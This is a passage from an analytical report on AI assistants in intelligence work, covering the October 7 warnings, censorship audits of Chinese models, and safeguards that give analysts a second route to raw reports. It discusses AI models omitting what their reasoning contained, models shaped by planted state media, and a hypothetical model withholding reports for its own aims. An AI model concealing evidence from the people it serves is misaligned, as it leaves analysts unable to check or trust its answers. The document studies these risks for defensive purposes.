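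| Reports to senior commanders did not say whether a finding came from a person or an AI system | 2 |
| An audit found that some AI systems misunderstood important Arabic slang | 2 |
| The emphasis on technology weakened the "culture of warning" and was a significant reason for the surprise | 2 |

The unit had good reasons for some of these changes. Israel built a shared database, "the pool", because intelligence units had not shared enough with soldiers in the 2006 war in Lebanon. The unit also collected more messages than its analysts could handle. But putting information in a shared database doesn't make anyone responsible for acting on it. Lawfare reports that a former Unit 8200 official thought the unit had moved away from analysis towards building technology and adding to the pool. Lappin reports in *"There was no focal point on Oct. 7"* that a former commander of the unit blamed the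 lack of a central mechanism for raising the alarm.

One of the newspaper's examples closely resembles the report about "the furniture". Hamas members often used *batikh*, the Arabic for watermelon, to mean a bomb, and the software could not distinguish these conversations from ones about fruit. Showing analysts every mention would have included the coded ones but overwhelmed the analysts with irrelevant calls. "Do I really want to hear about every watermelon in Gaza?" one person asked. An Arabic speaker who knew the callers might have recognised the code from the way they talked.

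An analyst could click on a prediction to see the information behind it, but senior commanders were not told which findings came from software. One former official doubted that even the people preparing the reports always knew. If a commander reads that calls in Gaza seem normal, it matters whether an experienced Arabic speaker listened to them or a program with a known weakness in slang processed them. This is one reason to record how each finding was made.

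The "culture of warning" was the custom that even junior analysts could bypass their bosses and alert senior commanders. According to the newspaper, an experienced analyst who had found Hamas's plans could not get a meeting with the unit's top commanders in time. An agency can lose this second route for warnings even if analysts still have access to every database.

The Israeli military rejected the newspaper's criticism of its AI, but its published replies addressed how it chose targets, not the missed warning. It said that compiling information effectively made the process more accurate, and that an officer had to approve every recommendation. The unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, declined to comment. According to Yehoshua in *October 7 was not an accident*, he later criticised the military's investigation for failing to ask the most important questions.

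### The people who saw it coming

Hanauer and Connell (2024) argue instead that Israel had plenty of warning and that its leaders dismissed it. In *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research centre, they blame leaders for moving intelligence resources away from Gaza and for refusing to question their belief that Hamas did not want a war.

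More than a year before the attack, Israel had obtained Hamas's 40-page plan, which the military called "Jericho Wall". The plan described an attack on a Sabbath or Jewish holiday, with drones disabling cameras and communications before fighters entered villages and bases. In July 2022 an intelligence officer responsible for Gaza told senior commanders that such an invasion was the most serious threat their forces there faced, but the commanders thought Hamas was incapable of it.

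In the weeks before October 7, border sentries reported that Hamas's elite fighters were training almost every day, including on models of Israeli villages and a tank. A sergeant in Unit 8200, identified only as "V", emailed senior officers that Hamas's plan was "no longer a plan only on paper". A lieutenant colonel had answered V's warnings with "It sounds imaginary to me."

The domestic security service, Shin Bet, also had a report from a human source that Hamas would attack in the week after Yom Kippur. Its managers did not pass the report on because they assumed they would receive more intelligence if an attack was imminent. But Shin Bet had few human sources in Gaza, so it had little reason to expect a second report even if Hamas was about to attack.

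Hanauer and Connell rely heavily on press reports, so their study is not fully independent of the journalism about the attack. They list too much reliance on technical collection among the causes, along with the closure of a unit that monitored open sources. Their account and the newspaper's could both be right, since leaders could more easily dismiss junior analysts once the custom of listening to them had weakened.

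### What the inquiries have found

In February 2025 the Israeli military published the main results of its investigation, which partly support each explanation. The investigation found that Israel had long misunderstood Hamas. It also found that knowledge of the enemy's language and culture had declined among researchers and collectors, according to Jewish Insider's *Stuck in a ‘campaign between wars,’ Israel lost sight of its enemy* (2025). The Center for Israel Education (2025) lists overreliance on technological surveillance among the findings.

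However, the military's account of the warnings is hard to reconcile with Hanauer and Connell's. According to Zitun's *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'*, the military's investigation found that nobody, even at the lowest level, had detected "any sign of this event in advance". Yet it also identified at least ten warning signs in the previous two years. The investigators may have meant that nobody predicted the timing. That would be easier to defend, but V's email shows that at least one person thought the danger was urgent.

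An outside committee led by retired general Sami Turgeman reviewed these investigations and reported in November 2025. It found that the military had "high-quality and exceptional intelligence" but failed to interpret it, according to i24NEWS. Intelligence that arrived the night before the attack could have led to a clear warning if people had analysed it properly. This supports the view that a lack of information was not the main problem.

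Another retired general, Roni Numa, has led an inquiry into the handling of Jericho Wall. The military's chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, did not learn of the plan until after the war began, according to Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'*. Most senior officers who discussed it thought it described forces Hamas hoped to build, and only two or three junior officers insisted Hamas could carry it out. Some of the senior officers did not know that Israel had first found the core of the plan in 2018. People familiar with the inquiry think commanders might have asked for more troops if they had known Hamas had been developing the plan for five or six years.

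In July 2026, with his inquiry still under way, Numa also said he was shocked that serious people had thought speech-to-text software could replace listeners who understood Arabic and the culture, Israel National News reports. His criticism gives the newspaper's account some support from a named investigator, but he did not say that the software had missed a warning of the attack.

Israel still has no state commission that could also examine the politicians' decisions. A bill to create an inquiry commission passed its first vote by 65 to 50 on November 25, 2026, but needed three more readings, according to The Straits Times' *Israeli lawmakers advance Bill for Oct 7 attack commission inquiry* (2026).

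### How much did AI matter?

There seems to be no public evidence that an AI system hid a report that would have prevented the attack. The best-known warnings came from people who had read the plan, studied Hamas's training or watched the border. The AI tools the newspaper describes in most detail were for finding targets, not for answering analysts' questions. And Israel's leaders trusted a mistaken theory over their own evidence in 1973, long before they had such tools.

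The former commanders who blame the focus on AI may still be right that it contributed. If the unit had kept more Arabic specialists, they might have found clearer signs, and V might have had more allies. But we can't test this, and people who lost an argument about the unit's direction may be inclined to see the attack as proof that they were right. The case gives agencies a reason to worry about what they cut to make room for AI, but they can't use it to estimate how much harm those cuts do.

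A good AI assistant might have helped. An officer who read the 2022 version of Jericho Wall could have asked it when Israel had first seen anything like it. If the assistant had found the 2018 material, it would have provided the history that some commanders lacked.

Whether they would have acted on it is another matter. A warning has to get through several steps:

Chance of action = chance of collecting it × chance of showing it × chance of passing it up × chance that leaders believe it

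Suppose an agency collects a warning 80% of the time and its assistant shows 62% of what it collects. Analysts pass on half of what they see, and leaders believe a fifth of that. These rates are invented, but they show where improvement would matter:

- As things stand: 0.80 × 0.62 × 0.50 × 0.20 ≈ 5%
- With a perfect assistant: 0.80 × 1.00 × 0.50 × 0.20 = 8%
- With the same assistant, but leaders who believe three-fifths of warnings: 0.80 × 0.62 × 0.50 × 0.60 ≈ 15%
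- With both improvements: 0.80 × 1.00 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 24%

Leaders can't believe every warning, because some are false alarms and calling up troops for each one would be expensive. But if an agency's leaders dismiss most warnings, better search alone would help it little.

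## Could someone arrange what the assistant leaves out?

There seems to be no public evidence that anyone has deliberately made an intelligence agency's assistant leave out reports. But a foreign adversary, the company that supplies the model, the agency's own leaders or the model itself could cause such an omission. The evidence is strongest for suppliers, because several audits have found that models developed in China avoid subjects the Chinese government censors. If the assistant is an analyst's only route to the evidence, the analyst can't tell a deliberate omission from an accidental one.

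### A foreign adversary

Governments have long tried to deceive each other's intelligence services, and they adapt to the channels they know about. In 1973 the Egyptians knew Israel was listening, so they delivered the order to attack by hand. An assistant that every analyst uses gives an adversary one channel to study instead of many.

The assistant can be the better target even if it is harder to deceive than a person. Suppose a deception has a 60% chance of fooling each of five analysts who read the traffic separately, but only a 20% chance of fooling the assistant. If it does fool the assistant, it fools everyone who relies on the answer.

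- Chance of fooling all five separate readers = 0.6⁵ ≈ 8%
- Chance of fooling all five through the assistant = 20%

With the assistant, the deception fools an average of one analyst rather than three, but it is more than twice as likely to leave no analyst with doubts. The real gap may be smaller, because analysts with the same training and assumptions tend to make the same mistakes. But software behaves more consistently than people, so a deception that works once is more likely to work again.

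Published material can influence a model without anyone breaking into a system. In *State media control influences large language models* (2026), researchers gave a model extra training on Chinese state-coordinated media, and it then answered questions about China's political institutions and leaders more favourably. Commercial models also gave more favourable answers to questions in Chinese than to the same questions in English. The researchers measured how favourable the answers were, but not which facts they left out. They conclude that governments now have more reason to use their control of the media to shape what models say, but that incentive alone doesn't show that any government has acted on it.

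Planted material can deceive people too, as the small test of professional threat hunters mentioned earlier showed. If an agency went back to human readers, such material could still deceive some of them, though probably not all at once.

Adversaries target the systems that analysts use. *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, discovered a breach of a system for analysing open-source intelligence. The breach also affected the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, according to *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (The Straits Times, 2026). Investigators did not know who was responsible, although some early signs pointed to China. Both accounts describe the exposure of unclassified information,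 and neither mentions anyone changing it.

An agency could detect tampering by comparing a report in the assistant's collection with the copy held by the office that collected it. Planted material is harder to detect because all the copies match, so someone has to know enough about the source to doubt it.

### The supplier of the model

A supplier influences what its model leaves out through training, instructions and filters. Some limits are public, like those in Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense. Limits are more likely to mislead an analyst who doesn't know about them.

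Chinese rules introduced in 2023 require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that harms the nation's image. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models from 2023 and 2025, generally asking each question 100 times. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer 10% to 60% of the time, while the other five refused at most 2.8% of the time.

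An analyst would notice a refusal, but some of the other answers were more misleading. One Chinese model, when asked about internet censorship, didn't mention the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites, and wrote that the government manages the internet lawfully. Another answer described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist.

Some of these gaps may be accidental. Models learn from text, and Chinese censors have already removed a lot of it. If that were the whole explanation, the language of the question should matter more than where the model came from, but Pan and Xu found the opposite. The difference between Chinese and other models also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions. Both results suggest that companies limit their models deliberately, but the study was observational and can't prove it.

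DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, provides the clearest sign that a model can leave out something it has already considered. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) asked it to comment on 646 topics that Chinese authorities had censored. It gave no answer on 12 of them. On another 72, about 11%, its reasoning contained key terms from the question but its answer contained none. This never happened with 20 topics unrelated to China.

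Counting key terms is a crude measure. An answer can discuss a subject in other words, and the count would miss suppression in an answer that names the subject but omits the important facts. The researchers also gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model and compared its answer with R1's. Words such as "transparency" and "fact" often appeared only in the other model's version. This is weaker evidence, because two models will always word things differently. Still, an analyst who saw only R1's answers could not have told that its reasoning covered more.

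Western models also leave things out. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) analysed 156,486 descriptions of political figures by 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia. It counted an omission when a model left out a notable achievement or accusation that most of the others mentioned. It found some omissions or refusals across the whole group, mostly tailored to the supplier's domestic audience. But this method can't detect a fact that most models leave out. An agency that compared several suppliers' models would have the same limitation.

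More recent audits suggest that looking for refusals is not enough. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that many of the political answers the Chinese models gave in Chinese pointed users to official channels or offered heavily qualified help. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) tested models that interpret images. Their most common behaviour was to write a fluent answer that misrepresented what had happened. A search for typical refusal phrases would miss such answers.

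The language of a test can also change its result. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI, found that the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese but 7% in English. CAISI measured agreement rather than omission, but the result suggests that an agency testing a model only in English could underestimate the problem.

The subjects extend beyond Chinese domestic politics. UnderReported China's *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally* describes an Estonian analysis of DeepSeek's answer to a question about the atrocities in Bucha, Ukraine. DeepSeek acknowledged international concerns only vaguely and added that "China has consistently supported peace and dialogue."

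However, in most of these audits the models answered from memory, while an intelligence assistant is given the reports. A model that is vague about Bucha might still summarise an intercept about it accurately. The audit of image models is closer to an analyst's situation, because those models were given the picture and still changed the story.

A US agency is unlikely to knowingly put a Chinese model on a classified network, but it might buy a product without realising it was built on one. Such products seem to vary in how much censorship they inherit. *Guided Intelligence*, by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, reports that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the steering. But *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model that denied there was evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, and a model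 derived from it that acknowledged the evidence.

An agency should therefore test the product it plans to use. It could give the assistant pairs of reports that differ only in the country or leader they concern. If the assistant consistently summarised one version in full and left important facts out of the other, that would be good evidence of a built-in limit, whoever was responsible for it.

### The agency's own leaders

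The person who chooses what the searchable collection contains controls what analysts can find. Zeira had this kind of power in 1973, when only he could authorise the use of Israel's listening devices. If an assistant is the only route to the evidence, leaders could hide a report from every analyst by removing it from one index. There seems to be no public evidence that any agency's leaders have hidden raw intelligence this way.

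The CIA's recent withdrawal of finished intelligence shows how hard it can be to judge such a decision from outside. On February 20, 2026, the CIA announced that Ratcliffe had ordered 19 products from the previous decade to be retracted or substantially revised. It said they did not meet its analytic standards and were not independent of politics. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had identified them, and an internal review led by Ellis agreed. Hoodline's *D.C. Spy Shake-Up as CIA Yanks 17 ‘Biased’ Reports After Probe* (2026), an AI-assisted summary that draws on the New York Times, reports that the board had reviewed about 300 products, of which the agency retracted 17 and revised two.

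The CIA released redacted versions of three products: one from the Biden administration on women in violent white extremist movements, one from the Obama administration on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa, and one from the first Trump administration on shortages of contraceptives during the pandemic. The agency was therefore withdrawing work from more than one presidency, a spread Lyngaas also notes in *CIA retracts intel reports that agency says failed to meet standards*.

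A senior CIA official called the extremism report "a prime example of how CIA analysts should not be spending their time", according to New Kerala's *CIA Retracts 19 Intel Reports for Bias, Failing "Analytic Standards"*. The official said the report commented on foreign political debates instead of actual threats of violence. The official also objected that two of the reports relied on information from advocacy groups.

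Critics think the released reports were sound. Brian O'Neill, a retired CIA executive, argues in The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem* that they made clear judgements, cited their evidence and did not recommend policies. Stabile (2026), in *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics*, points out that the extremism report covered groups named in the first Trump administration's own counterterrorism strategy. Stabile adds that the board includes political allies of the president, among them the former congressman Devin Nunes. Senator Mark Warner, the vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that intelligence professionals should make such judgements (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Denounces Politicization of Intelligence Products*, 2026).

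The critics have a strong case on the three released reports, but outsiders can't read the other 16. O'Neill accepts that reviewing old work is normal in the profession, but he worries that analysts will learn which judgements bring punishment and become less candid. If he is right, leaders can influence what an assistant finds without deleting anything, because analysts will stop writing some of the reports it would have searched.

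It is also unclear whether analysts can still find the originals. New Kerala, citing the Washington Post, reports that the CIA would delete them from its databases and that US policymakers would lose access to them. Hoodline reports only that some documents were removed or updated. The CIA's statement does not mention deletion.

Agencies sometimes have good reason to withdraw material. The CIA was right to recall Curveball's reports, and an assistant that kept citing them as reliable would be dangerous. But an analyst investigating the Curveball failure would need to read them. An agency can meet both needs by keeping a visible entry for each withdrawn item, with the date, the reason and the name of the official who approved the withdrawal. Unexplained gaps in that list would be evidence that someone had quietly removed a report.

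### The model itself

AI developers have considered in published risk reports whether a model might try to influence government decisions to further its own aims. There appears to be no publicly known case of a deployed model deliberately withholding intelligence from an analyst for that reason.

The DeepSeek results show that a model's answer can omit what its reasoning contained, but they don't show that the model had an aim of its own. The subjects it avoided match what Chinese censors suppress, so the supplier's training or filters are a much more likely explanation. A model that treated reports differently when they affected its own future would be better evidence of such an aim. For example, an agency could test whether an assistant was more likely to leave out reports of its own errors than equally serious reports about a rival product. Even then, a supplier protecting its business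 could have caused the difference.

### Why an analyst can't tell an accident from a decision

Suppose someone wants to hide three of the 50 reports about the missile brigade. The assistant normally shows 62% of relevant reports, so it would have shown about two of these three. Hiding all three lowers the number it shows from 31 to about 29, and its recall from 62% to 58%. The earlier test with 20 known reports is far too imprecise to detect a four-point drop.

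A colleague who already knew about the three reports could do better. Suppose the colleague starts with a 1% suspicion that someone is hiding them, and that anyone who tried would succeed. If accidental misses are independent, then:

Chance that the omission is deliberate = 0.01 ÷ [0.01 + 0.99 × (1 − recall)³]

| Assistant's normal recall for such reports | Chance of missing all three by accident | Chance that the omission is deliberate |
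|---|---|---|
| 15%, as for oddly worded reports | 61% | 1.6% |
| 62% | 5% | 16% |
| 98% | Less than 0.001% | 99.9% |

An assistant that often misses reports by accident therefore makes it easier to pass off a deliberate omission as a mistake. Improving its recall reduces accidental omissions and makes deliberate ones easier to recognise. But the figures in the table are too high if the assistant tends to find or miss the three reports together. If it always finds all three or none, the 99.9% falls to about 34%.

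Records of how the assistant reached its answer can help investigators find where information was lost. If a log shows that the search returned a report and the model left it out, they know which step to examine, but they still may not learn why it happened. Noels and colleagues, who had more than 150,000 answers to compare, say it is often impossible to determine whether an omission was intentional.

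An analyst with no other route to the evidence can't begin this investigation, because the calculation requires knowing that the three reports exist and how often the assistant misses similar ones. The analyst could ask the assistant whether it has left anything out, but it might well answer "no" both if it had missed the reports by accident and if someone had arranged for it to hide them.

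## How can analysts keep a second route to the evidence?

A second route to the evidence lets analysts find and read raw reports when the assistant fails, and isn't blocked by the same failure. The best combination is probably a separate search tool, a small random sample of reports that people read every day, regular contact with the officers who collected the material, and occasional work without the assistant. Together, everything except the search tool would take roughly 4% of an office's working time. Under US rules, analysts should use all the relevant information available, but the rules don't seem to require agencies to keep a way to reach it without AI.

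### What makes a route independent

A second route should pass five tests:

- It has its own index, so it can find a report that the assistant's index lacks.
- It has its own permissions, so a lapsed permission on the assistant's account doesn't shut analysts out as well.
- It leads to the originals. If the agency keeps the agent's handwritten pages, a linguist can discover that a translator turned "furniture" into "household goods".
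- Somebody is able to use it, which takes language skills, knowledge of the subject and time.
- People use it regularly, so they find out when it stops working.

If an agency builds a keyword search from the text it has already scanned and translated for the assistant, the search may look like a separate route to the evidence, but both tools will miss a report that the scanner garbled. Agencies also need to keep the originals. Historians can't fully check the NSA's Gulf of Tonkin translation because the Vietnamese text is missing.

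Regular use is probably the easiest test to neglect. Suppose something disables the route once every two years on average, such as an expired account or a retired server, and nobody notices until someone next tries to use it. Each fault then goes unnoticed for about half the time between uses:

Share of time broken without anyone knowing ≈ faults per year × years between uses ÷ 2

With monthly use, this is 0.5 × 1/12 ÷ 2, or about 2% of the time. With yearly use, it is between a fifth and a quarter of the time. An analyst who opens the old search page only in a crisis therefore has a fair chance of finding that it doesn't work.

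### The missile alarms of 1979 and 1980

A second route to the evidence worked well during two Cold War false alarms. On November 9, 1979, displays at NORAD, the US and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, showed a massive Soviet missile strike on its way. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the US nuclear bombers. Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command plane, without the president. Within minutes, officers checked with the satellite and radar sites and learned that none had detected a launch. The displays were showing a test scenario that had got into the live warning computers.

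On June 3, 1980, displays at Strategic Air Command showed missiles coming from submarines. The number kept changing, and other command posts saw different figures. Bomber crews started their engines, but the sensors had detected nothing. NORAD's computers constantly sent test messages to the command posts to check that the lines were working, with a zero where the number of missiles would go. A faulty chip had turned some of the zeros into twos. The same fault caused another false alarm three days later.

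The sensor sites passed the tests for an independent route. Officers could contact them without going through the faulty computers. The sites had their own readings, and trained crews staffed them day and night.

US warning officers also follow a rule called dual phenomenology, which requires two physically different kinds of sensor to detect an attack before the officers treat it as confirmed. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket's engines, and radars detect objects in flight. In 1960 the rising moon caused a radar in Greenland to report missiles, and in 1983 sunlight on clouds caused Soviet satellites to report launches. Neither would have triggered both kinds of sensor.

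Requiring agreement reduces false alarms, but it makes misses more likely. Suppose each kind of sensor misses 5% of real attacks and raises a false alarm 1% of the time, independently of the other:

| Rule | False alarms | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm an attack only if both sensors detect it | 0.01% | About 10% |
| Investigate if either sensor detects it | About 2% | 0.25% |

An analyst worried about omissions needs to look at any report found through either route, even if it was missed through the other. Requiring agreement makes sense before launching a nuclear strike, but here it would exclude reports found through only one route.

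The alarms were easier to catch than a missing report would have been, because the displays showed something alarming and improbable, which gave the officers good reason to check. If a fault had instead removed real missiles from the displays, the screens would have looked normal, and the officers would have depended on the sensor sites to call them. A second route therefore has to send analysts some reports unprompted, as well as answer their questions.

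### Why two models over one index are not two routes

An agency might hope to get a second route by letting another company's model search the same collection. But a second model can't recover a report that the shared index or search has lost. In the earlier example, ingestion and search together kept 76% of the relevant reports, and the model then kept 81% of those:

- One model: 0.76 × 0.81 ≈ 62%, or 31 of the 50 reports
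- Two models over one index and search: 0.76 × (1 − 0.19²) ≈ 73%, or about 37 reports
- Two systems with separate indexes and searches: 1 − 0.384² ≈ 85%, or about 43 reports

These figures flatter both combinations, because they assume that the separate parts fail independently.

Even two separate systems would miss most of the oddly worded reports. In the earlier example, one system showed about 15% of them. Two models over one index would show about 22%, and two complete systems about 28%. An agency would be more likely to find the report about the furniture through a route that fails for different reasons, such as a person who knows the drivers' slang.

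### What each safeguard would catch

An agency can choose from at least six practical safeguards. The workload estimates below assume an eight-hour day, a 20-day working month and an office where ten analysts share 1,000 incoming reports a day.

| Safeguard | Test it most easily fails | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Direct search and browsing | Regular use | Maintaining a separate index |
| Daily random reading | Readers with the right skills | Six minutes a day each, about 1.3% of working time |
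| Contact with collectors | Access to the originals | Ten minutes a week each, about 0.4%, plus the collectors' time |
| A second system | Its own index | Another contract and security assessment |
| A log of searches and exclusions | Its own index | Storage, and staff to read it |
| A monthly day without the assistant | Its own index, if the older tools have gone | About 2.5%, if analysts get half as much done that day |

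With direct search, an analyst who has learned the code word can type "furniture" and find the report. An analyst who doesn't know the word can still browse the agent's last ten reports in date order and will come to the page about Thursday night, whatever its wording. Browsing rights would also have let the senators who investigated the Gulf of Tonkin look beyond the NSA's chronology. Browsing would have helped less with Curveball, because analysts already had his reports and needed to know whether he was lying.

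A manager who wants to save money should judge the search page by how many important reports analysts find there that the assistant missed, rather than by its number of visits. Ten visits a month could justify the expense if an analyst found a warning during one of them.

For the daily random reading, a program picks 30 of the 1,000 incoming reports, and each analyst reads three. The program should pick them before the assistant processes anything, and the team that runs the assistant shouldn't control the selection. Each report has only a 3% chance of being read, so the reading is a weak defence against losing one crucial report. It works better when several reports point to the same threat. If 20 reports over several weeks hint at an attack, the chance that an analyst reads at least one is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%, though the analyst would still have to recognise what it meant.

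Random reading is much better at exposing one-sided selection. The NSA's chronology used six of 59 relevant products. If a Senate aide had drawn three of the 59 at random, the chance of getting only products that the chronology included would have been 6/59 × 5/58 × 4/57, or about 0.06%. By reading just three reports, the senators could have learned that the chronology left some out. Analysts also learn from the daily sample what ordinary traffic looks like, and the agency gets some of the data it needs to estimate how much its assistant misses.

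Collectors can spot omissions because they know what they sent. The officer who runs the agent at the haulage firm knows what "the furniture" means and remembers the report. If the agency sent that officer a weekly list of the reports the assistant had cited, the officer would probably notice that this one was missing. The list might arrive too late for Thursday night, but the agency would learn before the next warning that the assistant couldn't handle this agent's slang.

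Talking to collectors can also correct a false belief about a source. In 1973 Israel's leaders could have found out whether the listening devices were on by asking the people who ran them. However, collectors may overrate their own sources, and every conversation about an agent slightly increases the risk of exposure. Conversations also can't replace the original material, because people forget details.

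A second system from another supplier can reveal limits that one company has built into its model, and can keep an office working if the first supplier suddenly withdraws. But it is a second route only if it processes the raw material and builds its own index. An agency that can't afford this for every question could use the second system for the most important ones and a random share of the rest. A plain keyword index of the original text would be cheaper, and its errors might overlap less with the first system's.

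A log should record which stores the assistant searched, the date of the newest report in each, what the search returned and what the model left out. An auditor could use it to spot a lost permission and to find the seven or so missing reports that the model dropped, but not the 12 that the search never returned. The log is sensitive, because a foreign service could use a list of everything analysts have asked to work out what a government is worried about.

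Once a month, analysts could spend a day answering a current question using only the older tools and their contacts, then compare the result with the assistant's. They would learn whether their accounts still worked and whether they still knew whom to call. The practice could also slow the loss of skill that the colonoscopy study may have detected. The question has to matter, though, because busy analysts will otherwise spend the day on paperwork.

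### How Israel built second routes and lost them

After the 1973 war, Israel tried to make sure that one office could never again control the whole picture. Bar (2024), in *7 October*, describes several of the changes from the point of view of a former senior Israeli intelligence officer:

- The Mossad and Shin Bet gained their own research departments, which could send both assessments and raw intelligence directly to political leaders.
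- Military intelligence set up a unit called "Other Opinion" to challenge the prevailing view.
- Analysts were to keep a checklist of signs of war and raise the estimated risk as signs appeared, whatever they thought the enemy intended.

The prime minister also gained a special adviser on intelligence, according to the Center for Israel Education's *1973 Agranat Commission* (2010).

Bar writes that by October 2023 the agencies had drifted back towards consensus. The dissent unit had fewer officers and a lower-ranking commander, and no longer had much influence. The checklist had largely fallen out of use. The head of military intelligence used to meet the prime minister at least every three weeks, but they met only once between that government taking office and the attack.

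The rival departments also lacked evidence of their own. Hanauer and Connell write that the Mossad and Shin Bet collected little noteworthy intelligence on Hamas's plans and offered little analysis of threats from Gaza. A second research department can interpret the same reports differently, but it can't supply evidence that neither department has seen.

Collectors used to push relevant reports to analysts. As the volume grew, the agencies instead put material into a shared database, the pool, and analysts pulled out what they wanted. Bar argues that analysts were unlikely to pull reports that contradicted what they already believed. Hamas's attack plan was in the pool, but the people who needed it never pulled it out.

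In 2021 Israeli military intelligence disbanded Hatzav, its open-source intelligence unit, and justified this partly by the availability of automatic translation and AI. Other units took over the work, but nobody now sent the results directly to the people who needed them. In 2023 Hamas published videos of fighters storming mock Israeli settlements, and Israeli intelligence "all but ignored" them, in Bar's words. Private companies in Israel had monitored some of the exercises. Analysts were free to watch the public videos, but the agency no longer had a unit responsible for sending them to analysts.

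A checklist or a dissent unit cannot recover material that nobody keeps. After 1973 Yoel Ben Porat, a former head of Israel's SIGINT unit, looked for raw reports that had contradicted the prevailing theory. He told Bar that officers had judged most of them unreliable and never filed them. This is a personal recollection from 1980, but the problem it describes is serious. If an agency keeps only the reports that seem credible at the time, later searches will make the prevailing theory look better supported than it was.

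Such safeguards can decay. If the prevailing view is right 19 times out of 20, a unit that always argues against it will be wrong just as often, and its officers may come to look like a waste of money. It would be fairer to judge them by whether they made their colleagues read evidence they had missed. In 2011 the US Director of National Intelligence abolished a comparable post, the National Intelligence Officer for Warning. The argument was that every analyst is responsible for warning, but Hanauer and Connell say that analysts receive little or no training in it.

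Even a second route that works well can only bring a report to someone's attention and can't make a commander believe it, as the dismissed warnings before October 7 show.

### What US rules require

Four US Intelligence Community Directives (ICDs) are relevant to this problem: ICD 203 on analytic standards, ICD 206 on sourcing, ICD 501 on access to information and ICD 505 on AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives* listed all four as of July 2026.

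Analysts must already try to see everything relevant. The Belfer Center (2024) traces this duty to a 2004 law that calls for analysis based on all sources of available intelligence. In ICD 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) tells analysts to use "all relevant information available", address critical gaps and acknowledge significant contrary information. A later amendment requires annual training in these standards.

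If analysts can reach reports only through the assistant, they could use everything it shows them, take that to be everything "available", and sincerely believe that they have met the standard. Agencies also review finished products against the standards, but a reviewer can't tell from sound citations what is missing. Analysts can take complaints about bias to ODNI's Analytic Ombuds, an independent official, but they can complain about a missing report only if they know it exists.

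The sourcing rules help readers find the evidence behind a summary. Under ICD 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, analysts should cite the most original usable source and give enough detail for readers to retrieve it. They must also keep a record of short-lived sources, such as telephone calls, for at least a year. An agency could reasonably apply the same rule to an assistant's answers.

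But ICD 206 makes it harder to tell readers what the analyst searched. Analysts may list supplementary references, but not solely to show the scope of their research, and ODNI tells them to avoid exhaustive source lists. This keeps products readable. A sensible compromise would be to add one sentence to the summary of sources that ICD 206 already encourages, stating which data stores the analyst searched, how, and up to what date. ExecutiveGov describes a newer standard for citing open-source and commercial information, including AI-backed services, but even better citations cover only the sources an analyst chose to cite.

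ICD 501 gives staff the duties to discover and request information that *Information Sharing and Audit Data* describes. An analyst who finds a report but can't open it may appeal under the ODNI's *Sensitive Review Board and Information Sharing Dispute Resolution Process* (2009). The office that controls the report must justify a refusal with specific facts. If the two agencies' review boards can't agree, the Director of National Intelligence decides. The time limits before the dispute reaches the director add up as follows:

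10 + 5 + 7 + 3 + 15 = 40 business days, or eight weeks

Analysts can ask for a faster review when lives are at risk, which they would need if the missile brigade were leaving on Thursday. The larger limitation is that an appeal normally starts with a report the analyst already knows about. If the assistant never shows any trace of the agent's report, the analyst won't know to request it.

ICD 505, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), comes closest to addressing assistants directly. Agencies must audit their AI periodically, test it for unexpected changes in performance and trace data from input to output as far as practicable. They should normally tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced what they receive. Staff must be able to "review, challenge, and reject or replace" AI findings when appropriate.

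Those are valuable protections against a false answer, but if the AI leaves out a report, staff have nothing to reject. ICD 505 doesn't require agencies to keep a way of finding reports without AI. ODNI could close this gap by adding a clause that requires each agency to maintain one and test it regularly.

ICD 505 draws its minimum safeguards from two documents that the Biden administration issued in October 2024. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the memo tells security agencies to adopt AI faster and revokes some Biden-era restrictions. It is unclear how many of ICD 505's safeguards will survive.

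The memorandum could also make a second supplier more useful. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) notes that agency heads must end agreements with companies whose "pattern of conduct" is inconsistent with administration policy. An agency could therefore lose an assistant for reasons unrelated to how well it works.

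Proposals within the profession go further than the directives in some respects. One set of five would have agencies:

- label what AI contributed and describe the prompts
- enforce methods that encourage dissent, such as devil's advocacy
- combine several models with human judgement
- train analysts in AI's limits
- keep audit logs and review cases where AI led to mistakes.

Describing the prompts would be particularly useful, because a reviewer could see that the analyst had asked only for signs that the brigade was staying. Combining several models could also keep analysts from all settling on the same interpretation. But all five measures could be in place while every analyst and model used the same index. A devil's advocate who has read the same 31 reports can question what they mean, but probably won't think of the furniture.

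### Secrecy

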